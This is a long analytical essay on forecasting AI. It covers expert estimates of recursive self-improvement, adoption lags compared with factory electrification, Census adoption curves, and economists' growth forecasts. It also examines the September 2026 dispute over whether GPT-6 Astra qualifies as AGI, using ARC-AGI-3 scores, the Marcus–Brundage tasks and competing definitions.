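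In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029, fitting three years of progress into one. The median superforecaster gave it 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Someone could accept both forecasts by expecting AI to automate research but a limited supply of chips to keep progress from speeding up that much. Clark's forecast also came nine months later, after a period of rapid progress.

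In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Clark and others published a joint paper on the subject, signing in a personal capacity. According to GovAI's summary, preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, and could compress years of progress into months or less. The paper treats this as a possibility that governments should prepare for. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the paper also accepts that hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. The joint paper shows that people who build these systems take a short gap seriously, but it adds little to the measurements.

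### Observations that would separate the views

The speed of AI progress alone will not settle the dispute. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that a loop can pass the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without passing it, for example because companies are spending more on chips. More specific observations would help:

- **Productivity from one model to the next.** A company could give randomly chosen research teams a new model while others kept the old one. A gain of well over 15% for each point on the Epoch index would favour a short gap.
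- **More AI researchers with the same chips.** If teams with many more AI workers but no extra computing power made little additional progress, experiments would be the bottleneck, and the gap would depend on how fast companies could build data centres.
- **Time between generations.** People who expect a gap of months should see the time needed to develop and train each new model fall sharply. If it stays near its present length, a short gap requires enormous improvements in each generation.
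- **Spread to other work.** Rapid gains in programming and mathematics, with slow gains in management or patient care, would point to a long wait for superintelligence even if AI research became fully automatic.
- **Progress when spending levels off.** If the growth in chips and staff slowed but AI kept improving faster and faster, that would be strong evidence for a self-sustaining loop.

The companies hold most of the necessary data. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, so outsiders might not see the systems that matter most. According to InfoCom, the September paper proposes placing auditors inside the companies and requiring the companies to report the share of research they have automated, their rate of progress and how they divide research spending.

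## How long from capability to widespread use

An AI company that automated its own research would still have to sell the results to hospitals, banks and builders, which might take decades to make full use of them. Economists who expect a long wait point to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. People who expect a short wait reply that AI is software delivered over existing connections, and that a capable system could help install itself. Sarma and colleagues treat this dispute as separate from the one about when AGI will arrive. If AGI came in 2032, ubiquitous integration could follow within a few years on the short view, or after 2050 on the long one.

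### What electricity required of factories

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, because factories were laid out for steam power. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine turned every machine through belts and shafts, so owners stacked the floors around the engine and ran all the belts at the same speed.

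An owner who replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor kept all those constraints. The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work required, spread them over a single storey and switch off the ones they didn't need. These changes often required a new building, new machines and workers with different skills. An owner whose steam plant still ran well therefore had good reason to wait until it wore out. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used this history to explain why productivity was growing disappointingly slowly even though companies were buying computers.

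The length of the lag depends on the starting date. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that electricity made a sizeable contribution to American productivity only from 1920. That was almost four decades after the first power stations and two decades after 1900, when electricity began to reach manufacturing in earnest. By 1930 electricity provided 80% of the power in manufacturing, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025). Counted from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, a lag of two to four decades would put AI's effect on national productivity between 2042 and 2062.

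Fiszbein and colleagues dispute the usual explanation for the lag. Early power companies could not send electricity far at a reasonable cost, so cheap electricity was mostly limited to factories near hydroelectric plants. Energy-intensive industries had more to gain from it. If electricity raised productivity quickly, these industries should have pulled ahead first near the plants, and they did. The effect was visible by 1900 within 70 kilometres of a plant. By 1920, being that close had added about 10% to the productivity growth of an energy-intensive industry, compared with one that used little energy. Factories there also reorganised within ten years, with more machinery, fewer craftsmen and a wider variety of jobs. When the team compared industries without regard to location, the long lag reappeared.

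Much of the national delay may therefore have come from a shortage of cheap power, and less of it from slow-moving managers than the standard account suggests. That makes electricity a weaker precedent for slow AI adoption, because a small firm with an internet connection can rent much the same model as a large bank. But the advantage after twenty years was only 10%, too small to call a transformation, even in the industries with the most obvious use for the new technology. Many firms see no such use for AI. In early Census Bureau surveys reported by Fortune (2024), lack of need was a common reason for not using it.

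### How far AI has spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 800 million people used it every week, or about a tenth of the world's population. No power company could have connected customers nearly that fast. But ChatGPT's users already owned a phone or a computer, so its growth depended on decades of earlier investment.

Firms have adopted AI more slowly. The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks, and the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. Between December and early May, it fluctuated between 17% and 20%, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

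Older figures are not comparable because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services, and on that question Fortune gives 3.7% for autumn 2023 and 5.4% for February 2024. It now asks whether a firm uses AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a chart that joins the two series shows a jump caused by the new wording. Use as measured by the older question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, while the rise from 18% to 22% is equivalent to about 35% a year. Adoption may have slowed, or the broader question may include firms that were already using AI for marketing or bookkeeping.

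Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption a few months ahead. In a Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, described in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 22% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, close to the share using it in July 2026. Few firms have plans for 2036, so their expectations are less useful for predicting adoption over a decade.

### Drawing a curve through two figures

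A forecaster who wants a date for near-universal use can put a logistic curve through the two recent Census figures. On such a curve, the odds grow by the same percentage every year. (The odds are the share of firms that use AI divided by the share that don't.)

- In November 2025 the odds were 18/82, or about 0.22.
- In July 2026 they were 22/78, or about 0.28. That is a rise of 28% in eight months, or 46% a year.
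- When 90% of firms use AI, the odds will be 90/10, or 9, which is 32 times the July figure. At 46% a year, that takes 9.2 years.
- When 99% use it, the odds will be 99, or 351 times the July figure, which takes 15.6 years.

The curve passes half of firms at the end of 2029, 90% around 2036 and 99% around 2042. Small changes in the assumptions move these dates a long way:

| Assumption | 90% of firms | 99% of firms |
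|---|---|---|
| 18% and 22% are exact, and every firm adopts eventually | 2036 | 2042 |
| Fastest growth that rounds to the same figures (17.5% to 22.5%) | 2034 | 2039 |
| Slowest growth that rounds to the same figures (18.5% to 21.5%) | 2039 | 2047 |
| 8% of firms never adopt | 2039 | Never |
| 20% of firms never adopt | Never | Never |
| Only firms that depend on AI count, and 2% do in July 2026 | 2043 | 2049 |

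Rounding alone moves the 90% date by five years and the 99% date by eight. A ceiling on adoption matters even more, and some businesses, such as a window cleaner who works alone, may never need AI. Today's figures can't reveal a ceiling, because a curve that levels off at 80% of firms stays within four percentage points of the unlimited curve until the middle of 2030. By late 2035, it has reached only 75%, while the unlimited curve has reached 90%.

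The last row uses an invented starting point of 2% for the share of firms that would have to stop work if their AI were switched off. The row also assumes that this share grows as fast as ordinary use, which may be too fast, since a firm can start using AI in an afternoon but usually takes much longer to depend on it.

The method would also have failed in February 2024. The same kind of curve, drawn then through the figures of 3.7% and 5.4% and treating them as five months apart, would have predicted use by 36% of firms in July 2026 and 90% by the middle of 2029. The actual July figure was 22%, even though the Census Bureau was by then asking a broader question. Two readings a few months apart are a poor basis for predicting a date ten years away, but they are enough to show that 90% use by 2030 would require a sharp acceleration.

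### What should count as use?

The Census figures measure only the share of firms that use AI, and they count a corner shop the same as a supermarket chain. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that the 18% of firms using AI employed 32% of workers. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. If the odds of use grew by 46% a year on every measure, AI would reach 90% of firms in 2036, firms employing 90% of workers in 2034, and 90% of individuals in 2033.

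None of these figures measures how much of the work AI does. Anthropic has tried to measure this by comparing the tasks that a language model could speed up with the tasks for which people use its model, Claude, at work. *Anthropic's New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot* (Romero, 2026) gives the figures as 94% and 33% for computing and mathematical occupations, and nearly 90% and barely 20% for legal work.

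Anthropic expects use to catch up with ability as AI improves and more people adopt it. Romero suspects that the gap between ability and use also partly reflects AI performing worse in real work than in laboratory tests. If he is right, some of what looks like slow adoption is overestimated capability. Lawyers, for example, may not use a program because it cannot yet do the task well enough to be worth the trouble. The measured gap is probably too wide in any case, because it leaves out people who use other companies' models. But Romero's point affects any estimate of the lag, because a forecaster who dates the capability too early will overestimate how long adoption took.

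### What economists expect from very capable AI

One way around this problem is to ask forecasters to assume the capability exists. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, between October 2025 and February 2026. Their main sample was 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants took eight hours on average to answer the questions.

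Karger and colleagues asked participants to forecast the American economy, first overall and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, outdo any freelance programmer or paralegal, and write a book good enough to have won a Pulitzer Prize in 2025. Robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario assumes that AI can do these things as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but not that anyone is using it. The researchers told participants that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use.

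These are the median forecasts for the middle of the century. Growth is the annual average for 2045–2049, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% at the start of 2025:

| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation in 2050, overall forecast | Participation in 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
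| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The median economist, told that machines will outperform people at most work by 2030, expects them to add only one percentage point to annual growth about twenty years later. The extra growth would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050, but overall growth would still be slower than the just over 4% a year that the United States had between 1951 and 1973. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation under the rapid scenario to AI, or about 10 million jobs, and the rest mostly to an ageing population.

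Economists' most common reason for expecting so little was that technologies spread late and unevenly. They also mentioned trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. But their combined forecasts for the rapid scenario still include a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s exceeds 8.4% a year, and roughly a one-in-seven chance that fewer than 45% of adults are in the labour force by 2050.

These results show that economists do not expect capability alone to transform the economy quickly, but not how long widespread use would lag behind capability. Growth of 3.5% could mean that half of hospitals use very capable AI and benefit greatly, or that all of them use it and gain little.

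Anthropic's economists have built a model that treats capability and adoption as separate inputs. In the middle scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of that work without it. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that AI would then perform or assist with 12% of tasks across the economy, and the economy would be 8.3% larger than without AI. In the extreme scenario, AI is better than people at the vast majority of knowledge work, firms adopt it quickly, and growth reaches 15% a year.

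For office work, that AI is much like the one in Karger and colleagues' rapid scenario, for which economists forecast average growth of 3.3% in the late 2020s. Most of the gap between 3.3% and 15% must therefore come from assumptions about what happens after the capability exists. The 15% is a model result, not anyone's median forecast. The model leaves out policy responses and financial disruptions, and some economists who reviewed it thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

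### Do people disagree about capability or its effects?

Karger and colleagues separated experts' disagreement about how likely each scenario was from their disagreement about what would happen to the economy within it. Most of the disagreement about the long run was over the economic effects. For example, two economists could both give rapid progress a 14% chance, while one expected it to bring 3% growth and the other 8%.

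This probably overstates the disagreement about effects, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030, while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Someone who expects AI to keep improving after 2030 will forecast more growth than someone who expects it to stall. The calculation counts this disagreement about later capability as a disagreement about economic effects.

A survey published in October 2026 seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, a report from Anthropic's research institute, compared 10,980 American adults with 1,334 of the company's own staff. The two groups largely agreed about present-day AI. About a quarter of each thought it could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da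 Nobel entro il 2030*. They parted over the future:

| Belief | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to conduct such a study by 2027 | 38% | About 90% |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own work AI will be able to do by 2030 (workers only) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 (workers only) | 5% | Over 50% |

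Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely agree on how AI progress would affect jobs but expect different amounts of it.

The two groups also differed on how much time AI saves. Among American adults who use AI at work, 26% said that a suitable task takes a quarter of the usual time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, which gave median growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about time saved accounted for the largest part of that gap, according to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. Time saved depends partly on the AI and partly on the workplace.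 For example, a programmer at Anthropic can hand over a whole task, while a hospital clerk may have to copy the result into three old databases.

The calculation applies the same economic model to everyone, so it cannot show whether people disagree about how the economy works. Its results also differ from people's direct forecasts of growth. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public's median forecast was 2.4% a year for the late 2020s, less than half the 5.4% that the model derived from the public's beliefs about AI. The surveys took place several months apart and covered slightly different periods, which could explain some of the difference. For the rest, either people have not worked out what their beliefs imply, or they expect obstacles that the model omits.

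The two surveys are compatible because Karger and colleagues measured disagreement among experts about the middle of the century, while Sacher and colleagues compared outsiders' and insiders' expectations for the next four years. Anthropic's staff, like the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, have inside knowledge and a stake in high expectations. They expect AI to do most of their work, yet 95% thought the company's headcount would grow within a year, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

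### What could slow AI down, and what could speed it up

Unreliability is the obstacle to widespread use that people mention most, but whether it can delay use after AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI has to be as reliable as a professional, as AI has to be in the rapid scenario of Karger and colleagues, developers will have solved the problem before AGI arrives. Unreliability can still cause a long delay if AGI only has to pass tests.

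Liability and regulation would still slow adoption. A hospital needs to know who pays when the program misses a tumour, and an insurer may want several years of claims before it sets a price. The company that sells the program could shorten the wait by accepting liability. Regulators could also move faster if AI helped them read applications, but not if they wanted to see how patients fared after five years. Advertising agencies have hardly any of these worries, so the whole advertising industry could change while hospitals were still running trials.

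People who expect slow diffusion, including Narayanan and Kapoor, put most weight on reorganisation. AI could help with the technical part by writing software that connects old databases or teaching staff to use the new system, but it cannot make a surgeon and a finance director want the same thing. New firms have less to reorganise, just as a new factory could have a motor on every machine from the start. If start-ups built around AI took customers from older companies, an industry could change without those companies adapting. This is easier in accountancy than in hospital care, where a newcomer needs buildings, licences and patients.

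Physical work may take longest. Anthropic's account of its model gives the example of a nurse and notes that AI cannot bathe a patient. Robots that could do so would have to be manufactured, at a pace that depends on the supply of metal, motors and funding. Software is therefore a poor comparison for physical work, and electrification is again a reasonable one.

Some of the adjustment needed for widespread use may also happen before AGI arrives. A hospital that has already connected a scan-reading program to its records can switch to a better model in a day, much as a factory that already had wiring could add another motor. On this view, the adjustment began in 2022, and much of the economy would be ready for AGI if it arrived late. The counterargument is that today's hospitals are arranging their work around a program that helps radiologists. A program that replaced radiologists would require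 a different arrangement, so hospitals would have to repeat part of the adjustment.

### What would settle it

The economist Anton Korinek, who helped build Anthropic's model, told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities grow and how fast it spreads. Anthropic's economists add that other economic shocks could hide the early signs, and that their scenarios diverge more sharply closer to 2030.

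If the odds that a firm uses AI keep growing by 46% a year, the Census figures will show about 29% of firms using it in July 2027 and 37% in July 2028. A much higher figure would suggest that AI is spreading faster as it improves, and a figure still near 22% would suggest the opposite. Even then, firms that already use AI could be using it for far more of their work, so the share of feasible tasks that people hand to AI is worth tracking separately, ideally with data from more than one company.

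AI's effects will probably show up last in national productivity, as electricity's did. Economists could look for them earlier by using the method of Fiszbein and colleagues. They would compare industries that stand to gain different amounts from AI, across places or firms that got access at different times, for instance because one country's regulator approved a system two years before another's. If the industries with the most to gain pulled ahead within a year or two of getting access, that would suggest that limited access causes the long lag. If they still took ten years with the same AI, slow reorganisation would be the more likely explanation.

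## Whether AGI has already arrived: the dispute over GPT-6 Astra

AGI has no agreed measure comparable to a count of the firms that use AI. In September 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether OpenAI's new system, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI. They had much the same evidence, so the episode is a good test of whether anyone can recognise AGI when it arrives.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

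OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch and published the day after it, Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now". He did not say which model had begun it, but he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold".

The AGI Society also quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and cites the interview, though the transcript does not appear to contain that sentence. This quote is a judgment about the machine, while the other remark is a prediction about what other people will accept.

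Brockman had come closer to defining AGI in the spring. StationLM's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* quotes him as expecting it within a couple of years. He said it would still be "jagged" but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The test's tasks may be harder than ordinary office work, but a system that fails more than a quarter of them has not clearly met even Brockman's description.

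Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors, with 400,000 more to come, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Huang had already declared AGI's arrival once that year, before Astra, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

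Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* suggested he was trying to sell the next generation of chips. Huang's commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want independent evidence. The most useful such evidence came from a set of small puzzle games.

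### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The ARC-AGI-3 test is based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. The organisation that runs it gave Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to show it the state of the game, pass on its moves and control how much of its earlier thinking it can still see.

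ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both arrangements. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations to fit its context window.

Astra's score depended more on how it retained memory than on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting. On the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

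The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because they all face the same conditions. The 99.9% score with the Provider Adapter is the better comparison with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a move ago without writing it down, and the adapter gives Astra something closer to that. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should also be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, which Astra did not do.

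The human comparison comes from about 500 members of the public, whom the testers did not select for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who finished it. Excluding people who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat. On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

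Astra was much less cost-efficient. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. The testers paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they completed, so the same sum would have paid people to play more than a thousand games.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it declined to say that Astra had reached it. When it launched its test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The test uses small games with fixed rules and definite goals, which real life seldom has. A newly hired ward manager, for example, also has to work out the rules as she goes, but the rules change, her colleagues disagree about the goal, and she cannot start over.

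That is a sound reason for caution, and it also limits what the test can establish. A score near zero was good evidence that a system was not an AGI, and a score near 100% only removes that evidence.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

When Marcus answered Huang he pointed to ten tasks from a bet he had made with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of 2024. The two had agreed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The right-hand column gives the bearing of the results that the AGI Society and ARC Prize describe:

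| Task | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and answer questions about it | None |
| Do the same with a new novel | None |
| Write short biographies without inventing facts | None |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Partial: the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are much simpler |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | None |
| Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Indirect: 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test |
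| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | None |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | None |
| Make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | None: a different OpenAI model produced the candidate |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Partial: OpenAI says Astra did this with one important proof |

"None" means those results don't test the task, and Astra may well be able to do some of these things. Anyone with access could try it on a new film or ask a lawyer to check its output for invented cases, so fairly cheap experiments could test part of this dispute.

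The candidate for a great discovery is a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced it within days of Huang's post. An unreleased model that the company describes as more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra translated it for a computer to check. Outside mathematicians still had to examine the result. The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with what another system did, which matters for any definition that requires a single machine.

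The list is also demanding. Three of the ten tasks call for work of prize-winning quality, so a system that did everything else would score seven, one short of the eight required. Few people could do even one of those three, and no one is known to have done eight of the ten. The bet sets a reasonable bar for showing that AGI has certainly arrived, but as a definition of AGI it would exclude practically every human.

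### Other definitions, and the gaps in the evidence

The AGI Society compared Astra's results with many tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted and that many of the proposed abilities had never been tested on Astra. It had results only from earlier GPT models for Turing's conversation test and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain.

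Adding the definitions from earlier sections gives this picture:

| Definition or test | Evidence on Astra | Is Astra an AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's (2023) | Earlier chatbots already met it | Yes |
| Turing's test and the Lovelace test | Earlier GPT models only | Not tested |
| A score of 100% on the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | No published score | Unknown |
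| DeepMind's "Competent" level | No standard set of tasks exists | Unknown |
| OpenAI's Charter | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench, but nothing that covers most paid work | Not shown |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's | No comparison with top professionals in every desk job | Not shown |
| Nilsson's employment test | Astra has no body, and many jobs are physical | No |

GPT-6 Astra clearly meets only one of the definitions of AGI, and systems had already met that one three years earlier. Agüera y Arcas defends it by arguing that predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of nearly everything people write about. He calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that has mastered it can go on to master all the others. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or play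 chess. He thinks language models are different because nothing in them cleanly separates language from reasoning.

Two pioneers of AGI research told Musser that today's machines still fall short. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. This is close to Chollet's view, and Astra's efficiency at games only partly addresses it, because Astra had already been trained before it made its first move. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. His first point is an odd objection to AGI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can would match a very capable human.

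### Forrester's case that AGI has arrived

The research firm Forrester is a counterexample to the complaint that people announce AGI without defining it. In August 2025 it had described AGI as software that can pursue goals on its own across different fields by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to come in four stages, beginning with a "competent" one between 2026 and 2030. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* concludes that Astra has reached the first stage.

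Forrester's evidence is uneven. It cites the software libraries that Astra wrote during the ARC-AGI-3 games as evidence of tool-building, and describes them together with the 62.7% score. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote that code in a third, more advanced harness that gave it a protected space to run programs. The ability seems real, but the 62.7% run used a different harness and is not evidence of it.

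On learning, the firm admits that when a session ends, Astra loses whatever it learned, so it passes "just barely". On collaboration, Astra can ask what a user wants but doesn't adapt to a person's preferences over months. The first stage also requires a system to carry out connected tasks over several days, and the article gives no evidence that Astra can do this.

A more serious problem is that the first stage, competent AGI, doesn't fit Forrester's general definition. A competent AGI only has to work well "within a specific domain under close supervision", while the definition requires software that acts on its own across several domains. A program that reads scans well while a radiologist watches could come close to meeting the first description, but most people would call it narrow AI. Forrester deserves credit for writing down its standard in advance, but the standard it says Astra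 has met is low.

### A poll of 103 researchers

The Cybernews poll described earlier ran from 1 to 9 October 2026, about a month after the launch. Playtech reports that all 103 participants had published or contributed to work on AI or machine learning, including preprints.

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| It could arrive within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
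| It will take three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| It is impossible | 3.9% | 4 |

The rest gave later dates or other answers. Even if Cybernews had polled a random sample of the whole field, the true share who think AGI exists could easily be anywhere from 15% to 31%. Its result may be further off because this was an online poll of volunteers. About 44% of the participants were in Europe and 21% in North America, where most of the leading AI companies are.

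Only six participants (5.9%) said superintelligence already exists. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough, compared with 52% for AGI.

The answers are also not entirely consistent. Twenty-three people said that AGI exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it. So at least three of those who think AGI is here did not say that the methods that produced it were enough.

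A month after the launch, researchers who had read the same definition still gave answers ranging from "already here" to "impossible". But the definition's key phrases, "a wide range" of tasks and "a well-trained person", leave out nearly everything a careful definition has to specify. One participant may have been thinking of most university subjects and another of everything an office worker does in a year.

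### Have the sceptics moved the goalposts?

Forrester thinks the dispute persists because independent experts keep pushing the meaning of AGI towards superintelligence. Musser recalls that the field did something similar for decades, redrawing the line between machine and human after each new success, from chess to chatbots. Few people now treat Turing's conversation test as decisive, although it was once the most famous goal in AI.

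However, the dates don't fit the charge very well here. Marcus and Brundage wrote their list nearly two years before Astra, ARC Prize said in advance that beating its test would not be proof of AGI, and DeepMind's levels date from 2023. Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to write one definition, the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, and then switching to the bet. But the bet came about ten months before that definition. Marcus can be criticized for choosing the harder of two existing standards, but he did not invent it after seeing the results.

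His standards had become harder to meet even before that. An earlier list of five tests, which Morris and colleagues discussed, included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen but did not require prize-winning books. ARC Prize may soon raise its standards too. It is considering how its next tests could measure recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, and very few people have ever improved an AI system or founded a new line of research. A test of those abilities could be valuable, but failing it would not show that a machine lacked something ordinary people have.

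Others have made the definition of AGI easier to meet. OpenAI's Charter required systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but in September the company's president spoke of "most people's AGI threshold", which commits OpenAI to far less. Musser finds that the leading AI companies have been trying to erase the distinction between machine and human that the field used to defend.

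Changing a test for AGI is sometimes justified. When machines could converse fluently but still invented court cases, people learned that conversation was a poor test of general intelligence. A critic who changes the test for this kind of reason should be able to keep the same definition of AGI and name something it requires that the new system cannot do. ARC Prize can do that because its definition covers every human skill and its games test only a few. A critic whose only objection is that a real AGI would feel more impressive is moving the goalposts.

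### AGI as an essentially contested concept

A second explanation is that no amount of evidence could end the argument. In 1956 the philosopher Walter Bryce Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", such as art and democracy. Competent speakers keep disagreeing about how to apply these concepts because people use the words to praise as well as describe. Two critics may agree on every fact about an unmade bed in a gallery and still dispute whether it is art, since calling it art also implies that it deserves a certain kind of attention.

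In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones argues that AGI meets several of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept. "Intelligence" is a term of approval, it has many parts that people can weigh differently, and rival camps know that the word is in dispute and use this to their advantage. He leaves open whether AGI meets another condition, that the rivals look back to a shared model example. He claims that better machines will not by themselves end a disagreement about what deserves the name.

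He therefore proposes a procedure for judging definitions instead of another definition. Someone who has to rely on one, such as a regulator, would take two steps:

1. Score the definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. This brings out choices that its wording hides, such as which humans a machine has to match.
2. Ask who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it later.

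Aguilera Briones applied the procedure to the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, psychological tests or learning efficiency. It could not be judged under the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and one sceptical position did not allow a yes-or-no answer. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the procedure but does not test it.

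The second step is easy to apply to September's claims. Huang stated no standard, made the judgment himself and sells AI chips. Forrester wrote its own standard, judged whether Astra met it and sells companies advice about AI. ARC Prize also wrote its own test, but it ran the trials independently of OpenAI and published the cost and conditions of each. None of them answers to an outside body that certifies AGI. The expert panel in the 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft would have been the closest to such a body, but it appears to have been dropped about four months before Astra came out.

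Some evidence supports this explanation. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 1% to 99.9% in six months, and the dispute intensified. But conventions sometimes settle disputes about words. In 2006 astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, and textbooks now list eight planets, though plenty of people still object. An institution with enough authority could do the same for AGI. Aguilera Briones replies that a convention would not be enough to govern AI, because someone would still have to say who may revise it and who bears the consequences.

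He also allows for factual disagreement, and there was a good deal of it in September. For example, nobody had shown whether Astra could do an accountant's job for three months, and the answer doesn't depend on what people think deserves to be called "intelligence".

### Clear from a distance, blurred close up

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has offered a third explanation, that AGI was a clear enough target while it was far away and became unclear only as machines came near it. Brockman similarly told Stratechery that OpenAI had at first imagined a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

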